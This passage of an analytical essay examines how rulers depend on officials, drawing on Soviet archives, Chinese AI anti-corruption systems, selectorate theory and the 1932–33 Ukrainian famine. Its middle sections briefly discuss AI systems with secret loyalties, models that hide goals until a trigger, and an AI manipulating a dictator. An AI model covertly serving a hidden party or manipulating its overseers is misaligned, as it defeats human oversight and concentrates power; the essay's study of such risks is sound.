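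Managers also had bargaining power because they knew when an order was a mistake. In another version of Harrison's game, the manager can offer the minister a better plan in return for a share of the gain. For example, she might spend 5 arguing for a project that would produce 50 more than the one he ordered, and ask for a raise of 20. If he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she is right, he expects 30 more output for an extra 25 (her raise and her costs), so he should listen. A minister with good forecasts of his own might find the project without her and keep the whole gain. But if he stops paying for such advice, nobody has much reason to tell him when his forecasts are wrong.

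How far AI can raise m across a whole economy is uncertain. Harrison argues that central monitoring worked best between about 1870 and 1970. Information kept getting cheaper during and after that period, but a growing share of output consisted of services and goods of varying quality, which are harder to measure than tonnes of coal. AI could reverse the decline in monitoring, because software can now read a report or inspect a photograph of a weld. But people also find it hard to judge whether a hospital or a research institute did good work, and an AI system trained on their judgments would have the same difficulty.

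### Many small dictators

This game repeats at many levels of a real hierarchy. Stalin gave orders to ministers, ministers to the heads of their departments, and department heads to factory managers, so almost everyone was an agent to someone above and a principal to someone below. Harrison calls this a nested dictatorship. Each office had the same structure as the one above it, and its head demanded loyalty from his own appointees.

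Stalin needed these small dictators because ten men in the Politburo could make only a few of the decisions that mattered. But even his closest allies acquired interests of their own once they took up their posts. Gregory and Harrison describe how Sergo Ordzhonikidze, as head of the party's control commission, led the campaign against disloyal managers, then became their strongest defender after Stalin made him minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich, Stalin's first deputy, took the state's side while he oversaw transport for the party, but began to demand more rails and investment as soon as he became transport minister.

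Delegation did not save Stalin time. Officials passed even trivial questions upward because anyone above them could overturn their decisions, and they could be blamed for what they had decided. Gregory and Harrison call this the "dictator's curse". One Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 69 participants and 171 points on its agenda, and in 1934 Stalin spent 1,700 hours in official meetings, the equivalent of more than 200 eight-hour days. In September 1933 he told his colleagues to stop sending him drafts on educational establishments and to decide for themselves, but a few weeks later he berated them for departing from his proposed distribution of tractors.

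An AI assistant could have read all 171 items and proposed an answer to each. That would have shortened the meeting, but officials would still have referred the items upward because they feared blame. Software that made the small decisions itself would reduce these referrals, since it has no career to protect. The ruler would save time, but he would know little about thousands of decisions made in his name.

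### Watching officials and replacing them

AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on officials in two ways. The ruler could use it to watch officials more closely, which raises m but leaves them in their jobs. Or AI could do the jobs itself, leaving no official to shirk, steal or refuse. So far, governments have made much more progress in using AI to watch officials than in using it to replace them.

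China's central government suspected local officials of tampering with air-pollution readings, so it introduced automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) compares readings just before and just after each city automated, which cities did on different days. Reported levels of PM10, a form of particle pollution, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimated change was an increase in more than 70 per cent of the cities, which suggests that manipulation was widespread. This is some of the best evidence that a machine can stop officials from misreporting something a sensor can measure, but few parts of a manager's job can be measured so simply.

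Newer systems compare records to detect misconduct. *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to catch corrupt officials"), by the Chinese commentator 马江博说趋势 (2026), describes a system in Zhejiang province that connects 153 government databases and runs more than 2,900 models on them. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red alerts, of which investigators confirmed 73 per cent. Comparing two lists is enough to reveal many of the offences. In one case from the city of Ningbo, a village official had drawn a public subsidy from one department and more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment insurance from another. Most checks still use rules that people wrote, and people decide what to do about each alert.

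The 73 per cent figure measures how often an alert was right. It does not give m, because nobody knows how many dishonest officials the system missed. Many officials evidently still think the risk is worth taking. Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses anti-corruption work during local inspection* (2026) reports that 412,000 people were punished in the first half of 2026, although a high total could reflect better detection as well as more corruption.

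Officials can also resist being monitored. An earlier Chinese system called Zero Trust, which cross-referenced data on officials' work and private lives, had helped to catch 8,721 of them by 2019. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, and Chen reports in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that officials were resisting it. A researcher on the project said the team had chosen poor and remote places "to avoid triggering large-scale resistance among bureaucrats", according to the Fanatical Futurist (2019). A ruler who wants to monitor officials needs other officials to install the system and hand over the data, which gives them a chance to obstruct it, though the size of the Zhejiang system suggests that they cannot always do so.

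Close monitoring deals with hidden disobedience, but open refusal is harder to deal with. A minister who threatens to dismiss a manager assumes that someone will enforce the dismissal and someone else will take the job. That assumption is reasonable if one manager disobeys. But if most of an army refuses to fire on a crowd, the ruler may know exactly who disobeyed but be unable to do anything about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even totalitarian states depend to some extent on people to staff their security forces.

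Soviet officials seldom refused orders outright, but they did bargain over them, and this could save lives. During the famine of 1932–33, regional party secretaries generally fought for lower grain targets. Gregory and Harrison report that the Ukrainian party's first secretary did not, and they link this to the millions of deaths there. A fully automated procurement system would have taken as much grain from every region as its objective required, unless that objective included keeping the peasants alive.

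Officials are not mainly protectors of the public. Ordzhonikidze's managers wanted easier targets, and those who resisted Zero Trust may have had bribes to hide. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracy relies on officials being moral agents, who bear responsibility for what they do. But it also cites the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal civil servant carries out an order as if he agreed with it. Most officials obey most orders, including cruel ones. Even if they rarely refuse, their ability to do so matters because a ruler has to allow for it before giving an extreme order.

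An AI system that replaced the factory manager would not want a wage or a rest, so Harrison's w and e would drop out of the game, as would the punishments. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that a state cannot imprison a language model, and concludes that trying to motivate AI agents is futile and that they could undermine the regime using them. "Futile" seems too strong, since developers do shape how models behave, though through training rather than threats. The ruler would then have an engineering problem instead of an incentive problem, and it might not be any easier, because a minister can usually guess why a manager would cheat but may have no idea why a model would.

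AI has not gone very far in replacing officials even in policing, where China's government has invested heavily. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but were not allowed to arrest anyone, and that the police described machines as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". He also discusses the political scientist Minxin Pei's objection that the party's control depends more on millions of human informers than on cameras. Weber accepts that this was still largely true, but expects robots to take over more of the physical work.

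Weber also mentions a disadvantage of bypassing officials that the command game leaves out. China's security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because such complaints draw anger away from the leaders in Beijing. If citizens come to believe that those leaders see everything and control it directly, they may blame the leaders when nothing improves.

### Winning coalitions

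*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) offers a theory of what happens when a ruler needs fewer people. It describes a political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few hundred generals, ministers and provincial chiefs.

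Leaders keep their supporters by giving them either private goods, such as money and villas, or public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. A leader's choice depends partly on the number of supporters he needs. Suppose he has 1,000 units to spend each year and can either divide them among his essential supporters or build a water system that every person in the country values at 5 units. If he has 1,000 essential supporters, each would get only 1 unit in cash, so he does better by building the water system. If he has 50, each would get 20 units, so he hands out the cash, and people outside the coalition go without clean water even though nobody set out to harm them. Cash is the better choice for him whenever he has fewer than 200 essential supporters.

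The size of the selectorate affects how loyal supporters are. A supporter who helps to overthrow the leader cannot be sure of a place in the next coalition. If the new leader chose a coalition of W people at random from a selectorate of S, her chance would be W/S, or one in 200,000 for a coalition of 50 and a selectorate of ten million. She also has more to lose in a small coalition, because fewer people share the private rewards. The theory therefore predicts that members of small coalitions drawn from large selectorates will stay loyal even when the leader is incompetent.

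The statistical support for the theory is weaker than its logic. A later book on the theory claims that the size of the winning coalition accounts for most of the effects people attribute to democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, object that the book's method produces omitted variable bias, so it can credit coalition size with the effects of factors left out of the analysis. For example, democracies also have courts and a free press, which could explain some of those effects. The theory is therefore better at explaining a leader's incentives than at predicting how much worse a country will become if its winning coalition shrinks by half.

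Recent writers on AI and power also conclude that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Bueno de Mesquita's work on the coalition that a ruler needs to administer the state and prevent uprisings. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), write that "even dictators rely on others", and argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers and civil servants. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that leaders of large projects have always had to persuade many people that the project is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. AI could make projects on that scale possible with less persuasion. All of this depends on AI that can do nearly everything officials and soldiers do. Hadshar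 says that AI may never become that capable, or that regulation may keep power spread out.

Which jobs AI takes over matters more for a ruler's security than how many. Replacing a million clerks with software could leave W, the size of the winning coalition, unchanged if the ruler never needed any particular clerk's support, though it would make a general strike of clerks less of a threat. Replacing the officers who command the troops around the capital could change W a great deal.

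### Engineers, suppliers and the system itself

Rulers who rely on AI would still depend on people, though perhaps different ones, to train the models, run the data centres and supply the chips and electricity. These people are fewer than the officials they replace, so a ruler can afford to pay each of them well. But they are also harder to replace than most officials, so they have much less to lose by changing sides. If a system needs 50 specialists and only 100 people in the country have the skills, each specialist has an even chance of keeping her job under a new ruler. The ruler's position would be weaker still if the chips came from abroad, because he cannot dismiss a foreign supplier.

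*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026), which models people and AI systems bargaining over what they produce together, suggests that controlling the hardware is nevertheless a strong position. In the model, an elite that controls computing and its supply chain can stay better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not share its goals. The rest of the population loses its leverage much earlier, partly because workers can replace one another. But the model treats the elite as a single group. A real ruler controls a data centre only as long as the people who run it obey him, so he still has to secure obedience within the elite.

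Physical concentration creates another weakness. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a forum post that applies the theory to AI, argues that power would become both more concentrated and more fragile, because AI relies on centralised infrastructure that enemies can attack. Two million officials spread across a thousand towns may be slow and corrupt, but an enemy could not disable them all at once.

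The developers may have the most leverage, because they could change whom the system obeys. The Forethought paper warns of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its official users but covertly serves someone else. Someone who compromises a single model could control every copy of it, without having to recruit people one at a time and risk one of them talking. Researchers have built models that hide their goals until a trigger appears, but nobody has shown a secret loyalty on the scale of a government.

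Less dramatic forms of control may be more common. In *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, the translator Cowhig (2026) introduces a Chinese essay on AI and corruption and remarks that automated auditing can favour centralisation, but that the results depend on who controls the data and who sets the criteria for suspicious behaviour. An official who can change those criteria could protect his friends without disobeying any orders.

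*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this with the position of Chinese emperors, who had the final say on everything but saw only what their ministers showed them. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past the slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports forward and hold others back, and their office eventually became more powerful than the chancellor's. Niu argues that AI systems that rank documents and draft decisions could acquire similar influence. The ruler would still sign everything, but approving a polished draft takes much less work than checking the records behind it.

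Niu also tests the idea with data from many countries between 2016 and 2024, and finds that governments with more capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. He suggests that such governments may deal with failures internally, without the public hearing of them. But they may also have fewer failures, and his data can't show which explanation is right. The history is more persuasive than the statistics, although the comparison between eunuchs and ranking programs is limited because the programs may have no ambitions of their own. Even without ambitions, a program can mislead a ruler, for example if its developers trained it to give answers that users liked.

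In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that replacing Soviet-style officials with AI might make centralised systems work better than decentralised ones. But he points out that the main danger to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, and that a ruler who gives AI too much power could become its puppet. An AI that manipulated the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts and the states, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

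Harari's argument is strongest where the ruler has already removed everyone who could contradict the AI. It also depends on the AI having aims of its own, or at least making errors that all push in the same direction. Hadshar notes that fear of such an AI could make power-seeking people less willing to use it. Such reluctance would slow the automation of the army and the police more than the tax office, where a mistake is less likely to get the ruler killed.

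Soviet rulers partly addressed the same problem by setting up rivals. Gregory and Harrison suggest that Stalin kept Gosplan because it did not have to answer for production and so could tell him the truth. He also gave other agencies overlapping duties. A ruler could likewise have AI systems from separate developers check one another. That would work badly if the systems shared training data or flaws, and someone would have to judge between them when they disagreed. If the ruler could not do this himself, he would have to trust an expert and so depend on a human agent again.

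### When the leader no longer needs the party

So far, "the ruler" could mean either a party or one person, and AI could strengthen one while weakening the other. A party's leadership may automate the state to control its officials better. But a particular person has to control the automated system, and if that is the party's leader, he may no longer need its other senior members.

Stalin gained personal control over decisions without computers. At the start of the 1930s he still had to bargain with the Politburo to get his way. It met weekly in 1929 but only once in the second half of 1937, by which time he was making decisions alone or with small groups he chose. He still required each member to approve his decisions afterwards, which made them all complicit. After his death in 1953, his successors partly restored collective rule. Gregory and Harrison regard why this happened as an unsolved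 puzzle, but one plausible reason is that none of the successors could run the state without the others. An heir who took over an obedient automated administration might not need colleagues in this way.

Forethought also argues that AI systems could later replace even the supporters who help a leader take power in a coup. Human rulers already seem to spend less on loyalty as they become more secure. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita conclude that the longer a leader has been in power, the less the leader spends in total on keeping a coalition of a given size loyal.

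Chinese officials have begun to use automated monitoring on party bodies too. *科技赋能政治监督* ("Technology Empowers Political Supervision", 2026), published in the party's discipline newspaper, 中国纪检监察报, describes a city system that collects data from 27 organisations to monitor the "political ecology" of the party committees under the city. The system gives the committees index scores, lists their main problems and issues warnings based on the level of risk. The party's discipline bodies run the wider programme, so it probably mainly strengthens higher party bodies against lower ones. It could also strengthen whoever controls discipline at the top, because a score for political health is easier to manipulate than a record of unemployment payments. Of the 412,000 people punished in the first half of 2026, 74 held posts at the provincial or ministerial level or above, but there are so few senior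 officials that we can't tell from this number alone whether they escape scrutiny.

Members of a governing elite therefore have good reason to support automation below them and resist it at their own level. They might insist that changes to the system need several signatures, or that different people control its data, its models and the troops. Such rules could keep power within the party without giving the population any more of it. The early Soviet Politburo also had rules for collective decisions, and Stalin ignored them when he moved against his last rivals. A software lock might be harder to ignore than a procedural rule, provided the engineers who maintain it do not answer to the leader alone.

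## How political survival enters an allocation rule

Whoever controls an automated planner has to tell it what to maximise. The program for the tractor factory finds the plan with the highest score, and the same method works whether the score measures the welfare of the population, the size of the army or the leader's chance of staying in power for another ten years. A computer can therefore solve the problem perfectly and still produce a plan that serves only the ruling party.

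The people in charge of a plan can use it to stay in power in three main ways. They can give some groups' output more weight in the objective. They can add a constraint that guarantees a minimum allocation to a group they need. Or they can keep part of the resource out of the plan and hand it out as they please.

### Weights, guarantees and reserves

In an invented example, a country has 100 units of electricity to divide between two plants. Plant A makes 3 units of output from each unit of power and can use up to 60 units of power. Plant B, in a region loyal to the party, makes 2 units of output from each unit of power and can use up to 80. If A gets a units and B gets b, the problem is:

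- maximise 3a + 2b
- subject to a + b ≤ 100
- with a between 0 and 60, and b between 0 and 80.

The efficient plan gives A all the power it can use and B the remaining 40 units. Output is 180 + 80 = 260.

If the leadership multiplies B's output by a political weight, w, the program maximises 3a + 2wb. The allocation doesn't change until w passes 1.5, because until then a unit of power scores at least as much at A as at B. Above 1.5 it scores more at B, so B gets 80 units, A gets 20, and output falls to 220. With a weight of 1.6, the new plan scores 316 and the efficient plan scores 308, so anyone who looked only at the scores would think the plan had improved. The switch is sudden because the example has only two plants, each with a fixed productivity. With hundreds of different plants, a rising weight would move power in many small steps.

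An official who could not change the objective could get the same result by recording B's productivity as 3.2 instead of 2. Lowering the weight on A's output below two-thirds would also produce that result, so a plan that punishes a disloyal region can be identical to one that rewards a loyal region.

A weight can also distort decisions that nobody meant it to affect. In the efficient plan, room for one more unit of power at A would raise output by 1, while more room at B would be worth nothing. With a weight of 1.6 on B, more room at A would be worth nothing, while room for one more unit at B would be worth 0.2 points. Engineers who relied on these shadow prices would expand B, the less productive plant, perhaps without knowing that politics was involved.

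If the leadership instead guarantees B at least 60 units of power, A gets the other 40 and output is 240. B would have received 40 units anyway, so a guarantee up to that level doesn't reduce output. Each unit above 40 moves from A, where it would produce 3 units of output, to B, where it produces 2, so the shadow price of the guarantee is 1 unit of output per unit of power. A ruler who needs the support of several regions can use shadow prices to compare how much output a guarantee would sacrifice in each, and secure loyalty where the loss is smallest.

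The leadership could instead hold back 20 units as a reserve and let the program divide the other 80. A gets 60, B gets 20, and output is 220. If the leader then gives the reserve to B, output returns to 260 and B has the same 40 units it would have had under the efficient plan, but its managers now owe half of them to him. If he uses the reserve to light the party's headquarters, output stays at 220.

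None of these devices proves a political motive. A government might give extra weight to a poor region or guarantee power to hospitals, and the algebra would be the same. An auditor who saw only the finished plan could not tell whether a region was favored because it was poor or because it was loyal. The Soviet archives are useful here because they record what people asked for, what the leaders decided, and sometimes why.

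### What Stalin maximised

Gregory and Harrison conclude from the Politburo's decisions that Stalin wanted the largest possible surplus of output over consumption, and that he used it mainly for investment unless war seemed close. The three targets the Politburo consistently set in the 1930s were the investment budget, grain collections and foreign exchange. Grain and foreign exchange mattered largely because they paid for investment. Between 1928 and 1937, Soviet real output doubled and real investment quadrupled.

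Stalin could not cut consumption without limit, because workers who got too little would slow down, strike or rebel. Suppose that workers who together consume 100 units produce 200, leaving a surplus of 100. If they get 80, they work slightly less hard and produce 190, leaving 110. If they get 60, strikes and absences cut output to 100, leaving only 40. A ruler who wants the largest surplus therefore chooses 80. Giving workers 20 more would reduce the surplus by 10, while giving them 20 less would reduce it by 70 and might start a revolt.

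This would explain why Stalin, who cared little about living standards, spent so much time on shops. Supplies for workers were among the most frequent items on the Politburo's agenda, and Stalin personally ordered consumer goods for cities where productivity was falling. He used the secret police's informers to follow strikes and factory graffiti. The Politburo also cut investment in 1933 and 1937, although nothing had forced it to. Gregory and Harrison reject the possibility that Stalin simply had occasional fits of generosity or financial caution, because he was so calculating and patient in other matters. Their explanation is plausible, but two cuts in a decade are not much evidence, and the Politburo's stated reason at the time, fear of inflation and rising construction costs, could also explain them.

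In terms of the power plants, fear of revolt acted as a guarantee for industrial workers. It protected people according to how much trouble they could cause and how much the leaders needed their work. On Gregory's reading, Stalin used rationing to hold down consumption without losing the effort of the most important workers. The principle was "He who does not work on industrialization shall not eat". A ruler who does not know exactly how little workers will tolerate has to leave a margin for error. If AI could predict unrest more accurately, the ruler could safely leave a smaller margin, and workers would be poorer.

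The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed a rival theory in 1992, in which officials created shortages on purpose to earn bribes. If a coat has an official price of 50 and a buyer would pay 80, the manager who controls the supply can ask for a bribe of up to 30. Raising the official price would send the money to the state instead. If the theory is right, managers would have restricted output and lobbied for low prices.

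Gregory and Harrison found no support for this in the archives. Producers constantly pushed for higher prices, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The documents fit better with the Hungarian economist János Kornai's idea of a soft budget constraint, a state firm's expectation that its losses will be covered. Firms with that expectation had little reason to economise, so they demanded more materials than the economy could supply. Stalin's government accepted the losses because it wanted to direct resources to industry and the army without being limited by financial rules.

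This evidence is about what caused the shortages. Officials and the leadership could still profit from them, because anyone who hands out scarce goods can grant favours.

### Who got the cars and trucks

Motor vehicles were among the scarcest goods in the early 1930s. Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the Soviet government, and his two deputies formed the commission that decided who got them. In *The Wheels of A Command Economy*, Lazarev and Gregory (2001) traced its decisions through the archives. Ministries and regions sent requests, Gosplan drafted a quarterly distribution plan, and Molotov's commission approved or changed it.

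In the first quarter of 1932, the number of cars that planners expected fell from 500 to 212. Gosplan and the commission each divided up the smaller number:

| Recipient | Gosplan's draft | Commission's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 41 | 48 |
| Large-scale industry | 20 | 32 |
| Reserve | 25 | 31 |
| Police | 13 | 20 |
| Moscow | 14 | 9 |
| Ukraine | 7 | 4 |
| Republics other than Russia and Ukraine | 20 | 0 |
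| Everyone else | 72 | 68 |
| **Total** | **212** | **212** |

The commission protected a few favoured customers and left the smaller republics with nothing. It had less reason to interfere when production went as expected. In the second half of 1934, for example, it changed Gosplan's drafts very little. Political preferences therefore seem to have mattered most when supplies fell short.

These figures cannot show whether the preferences served the leaders' survival or the country's needs. The army and heavy industry had official priority, and a leader who cared only about defence might have made the same changes. Gosplan also had its own reasons to spread the cuts evenly, since customers who lost out would complain to the leadership.

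Even an approved plan did not bind the leaders. In February 1933, the Politburo gave 525 of the quarter's 550 planned cars to a commission that monitored the harvest. Gregory and Harrison report that searches of the ministries' archives have found only one annual plan marked as final, for light industry in 1939. All the others were drafts that a superior could change at any time.

The commission also kept a reserve of vehicles outside the quarterly plans, and anyone could write to ask for one. Lazarev and Gregory (2003), in *Commissars and cars*, used these letters to test what the leaders were trying to achieve. They collected 557 civilian requests from 1933, 92 per cent of those that survive. For each one they recorded who the petitioner was, who supported the request, what arguments the letter contained, and how many vehicles the petitioner asked for and received. In 381 cases the petitioner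 got nothing.

Lazarev and Gregory compared two explanations. In the economic explanation, the leaders sent vehicles where they would add most to output. In the political explanation, vehicles were gifts to people whose loyalty the leaders wanted. Both lead to the same equation:

log V = constant + (1/(1 − θ)) × log W − (θ/(1 − θ)) × log R

V is the number of vehicles granted, R is the number requested and W is the importance of the request to the leaders. θ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the leaders gained much more from a petitioner's first vehicle than from later ones. The explanations differ only in what makes up W. It should depend on the petitioner's industry and expected output if the leaders were planning the economy, and on who he was and whom he knew if they were buying loyalty. Lazarev and Gregory could therefore put all these features into one regression and see which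 mattered.

| Feature of the request | Economic prediction | Political prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from a top leader | Helps | Helps a lot | Helped a lot |
| Famous petitioner | No effect | Helps a lot | Helped a lot |
| Signed in the petitioner's own name | Hurts | Helps | Helped a lot |
| Based in Moscow | Hurts | Helps | Helped somewhat |
| Support from planners | Helps a lot | No effect | No clear effect |
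| Economic argument | Helps | No effect | Hurt slightly |
| Money or a prior right to buy | Helps | No effect | Hurt |
| Pledge of loyalty | No effect | May help | Hurt |

The political explanation fit the results much better. Party bodies and control agencies, the largest of which was the secret police, had more success than ordinary local government, while heavy industry and agriculture did not. Some results did not fit, however. Foreign trade bodies did unexpectedly well, which Lazarev and Gregory think may be a sign of corruption. Pledges of loyalty hurt an applicant's chances, as did economic arguments and claims of a right to buy, which the political explanation predicted would make no difference. Lazarev and Gregory suggest that people with real connections had no need to cite rules or promise their support in writing, so doing either in a letter marked the writer as an outsider.

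Two cases show how being in Moscow could help. A delegation from the Young Communist League in Poltava, in Ukraine, spent two weeks in the capital and met one of Molotov's deputies, who promised to consider its request, but it received nothing. The news agency TASS, which had its offices in Moscow, also failed at first. A month later its director learned that more cars had arrived and wrote again, and TASS got its vehicles.

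The estimate of θ was about 0.1. If that is right, giving a petitioner one vehicle out of ten requested brought the leaders about 79 per cent of the goodwill they would have earned by giving all ten, so they did best by making many small gifts. But two of the three versions of the regression are too imprecise to rule out that the size of the request made no difference.

The finding that economic arguments did not help is weaker than it looks, because the commission often did not see them. An adviser called Gorbachev (probably unrelated to the later Soviet leader) processed most of the letters. He usually underlined the petitioner's name and the number of vehicles, and often did not pass on the calculations. This may explain part of the result, but not why famous names and powerful friends were so useful.

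The reserve was also a small and unusual part of the system. In 1933, heavy industry received about 18 per cent of the vehicles in the quarterly plans but only 1 per cent of those in the reserve. Party bodies received about 1 per cent of the vehicles in the plans and 12.5 per cent of those in the reserve. The leaders may have used the plans mainly for production and the reserve mainly for politics. Lazarev and Gregory infer that the same bias affected the plans too, but they did not test this. A single year of letters also cannot show that people who got a car became more loyal.

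The regressions correctly identified about three-quarters of the failures but only slightly more than half of the successes, leaving out 21 petitioners who were famous or had support from the top. Lazarev and Gregory compare the process to a lottery with rules about who may enter. They argue that this suited the leaders, because a person who gets a car under a fixed rule has a right to it and owes nobody thanks. But the unexplained successes could reflect friendships and conversations that were not recorded in the files.

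If gifts lose their value when they follow a rule, a ruler has a reason not to automate everything. He could let software distribute most of the country's trucks efficiently and keep enough of them to reward people himself. Software could also record every gift and whether the recipient had stayed loyal, whereas Molotov could not keep track of who received even this one commodity.

### Grain collection and famine in Soviet Ukraine

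Grain mattered far more than vehicles to the leaders and to everyone else. From late 1929, the state forced peasants onto collective farms and took grain from the farms' stores to feed the towns, build reserves and sell abroad. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed in 1932–33 range from 5 million to 10.8 million for the whole Soviet Union, and from 2.6 million to 3.9 million for Ukraine.

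*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reconstructs the harvest figures from a secret Gosplan report, because the published ones were too high. Ukraine's harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 16.8 million in 1931 and 9.1 million in 1932. The state took 7.7 million, 7.3 million and 4.2 million tonnes in those years, so its share of the harvest rose from a third to 46 per cent.

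After the 1932 harvest, people in rural Ukraine had roughly half a kilogram of grain each per day, about 30 per cent less than the 0.78 kilograms that Soviet guidelines implied they needed. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. The other republics grew about 1 kilogram per person per day, so the state did not need Ukrainian grain to prevent famine elsewhere.

On these figures, guaranteeing rural Ukraine 0.78 kilograms of grain per person per day would have required about 7 million tonnes, so the state could still have taken about 2.1 million tonnes instead of 4.2 million. That would have been roughly enough to feed Ukraine's towns, with almost nothing left for export, reserves or other republics. The estimate is rough, since it counts seed grain as food and leaves out potatoes and milk, but it suggests that there was a feasible plan under which far fewer people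 would have starved.

Markevich and colleagues then asked whether the state treated Ukrainians worse than other peasants. Nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so they compared 19 provinces in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus with different shares of ethnic Ukrainians. Among provinces with similar weather and urbanisation, an entirely Ukrainian population was associated with 51 more deaths per 1,000 people during the famine than a population with no Ukrainians. Normal mortality was about 21 per 1,000. A province's grain production per person did not predict its famine deaths.

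The state also took a share of the grain harvest that was 18 percentage points higher in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians, other things being equal. Markevich and colleagues estimate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine deaths would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine and 77 per cent lower in the three republics together. Unequal grain collection accounts for about half of this effect. Other policies probably contributed, including Moscow's decision in January 1933 to close Ukraine's borders so that peasants could not leave to look for food.

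Nineteen provinces are a small sample, and all of Ukraine counts as one of them. But the pattern remains when Markevich and colleagues leave Ukraine out, and it also appears among much smaller districts within the same province. They found no such pattern in the famine of 1892, under the tsars, so a lasting feature of Ukrainian villages is less likely to explain the result. The exact percentages are less certain. The model's estimate of excess deaths in Ukraine is about 1.5 million, well below the usual estimates, and the 92 per cent figure depends on the assumption that no other unmeasured difference between the provinces mattered.

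### Whether the leaders intended the famine

Unequal treatment does not by itself show that Stalin planned to starve Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues looked for evidence of intent in the five-year plan that the government published in 1928. The plan left an entirely Ukrainian province with 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than a province with the same production target and no Ukrainians. The difference was about a third of what a person needed. The bias therefore existed before the famine, but the production targets were so high that nobody would have starved if farms had met them.

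The leaders might have expected the targets to fail and wanted the deaths that would follow. Or they might have meant only to leave Ukrainians with less to spare, then decided to keep taking grain when the harvest failed. Markevich and colleagues hold the regime responsible in either case and think the open question is when it decided to let people die.

Other scholars put more weight on incompetence. Gregory and Harrison's survey, written two decades earlier, follows the historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who concluded that Stalin did not manufacture the famine and that the leadership later tried to limit the effects of its own bungling. Stalin did lower the grain targets in 1932, but aid to Ukraine that year came to about 15 grams per person per day.

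Naumenko's *Stalin's Famine* is more cautious than the joint paper might suggest. She argues that government policy created the famine but that this does not prove intent, and that one cannot tell from statistics whether the bias came from Stalin, local officials or both. There is no known document in which Stalin states an intention to target an ethnic group. In her account, officials found it hard to tell how little grain there was, and farms with surplus food could not sell it to hungry neighbours because the state had banned the trade and admitting to a surplus would have invited heavier collections.

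The historian Tauger disputes much of this. In 2023 he argued that Naumenko's work, including an earlier draft of the joint paper, left out crucial evidence and misdescribed the environmental disasters that ruined the harvests of 1931 and 1932. Naumenko (2023), in *Response to Professor Tauger's Comments*, conceded that the background to her own 2021 article oversimplified some points, but replied that he had ignored most of its statistical results. She did not answer his criticisms of the joint paper, which was still a draft. Tauger then repeated that her historical errors made her conclusions questionable, and they still disagreed about whether the regime had really prohibited private trade in food. Natural disasters could help to explain why the harvest failed, but they do less to explain why, among provinces with similar harvests, the state took more from those with more Ukrainians.

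Markevich and colleagues think the most likely political motive was fear of resistance. Ukrainians were the largest ethnic group in the main grain regions, and secret police reports suggest that they resisted collectivisation more strongly than others, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak. In August 1932, Stalin wrote that the government "could lose Ukraine". The link between ethnicity and famine deaths was also stronger in places that mattered more for farming. If this explanation is right, the leadership feared both workers and peasants, but gave the workers extra supplies and used force against the Ukrainian peasants.

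Ethnicity was a crude guide to who might resist, and Markevich and colleagues suggest that planners may have relied on it because they lacked better information. A government with detailed digital records could single out individual households instead. That might spare some loyal members of a suspect group, but it would also make everyone else easier to punish.

### Whether better computation would have helped

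In his Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu blamed the famine on Stalin's aims, which he thought might have included a desire to devastate Ukraine, and not on a lack of information or computing power. (Acemoglu's figure of five million Ukrainian deaths is higher than most of the estimates that Markevich and colleagues cite.)

The grain figures support his point about computation. It was clear without a computer that a region whose harvest had fallen by half from the previous year could not give up nearly half of what remained. The leaders had also received reports of starvation after the poor harvest of 1931, but they did not reduce collections.

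His claim that Stalin had enough information is less certain. Stalin insisted that peasants were hiding grain, and officials had no reliable way to check. If he believed it, accurate harvest estimates from satellite images might have changed his mind and saved some lives. If he mainly wanted to break the peasants' resistance, the same images would have shown his officials where to find any remaining grain.

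China's famine of 1959–61 is a harder case for Acemoglu's argument. It struck the Communist Party's own rural base, including the home provinces of its top leaders, and deaths did not follow ethnic lines. Economists cited by Markevich and colleagues say it happened partly because the government did not trust local reports and so could not adjust its grain collections. Better information would probably have saved more lives in China than in Ukraine, because China's leaders had less reason to want the affected peasants to go hungry.

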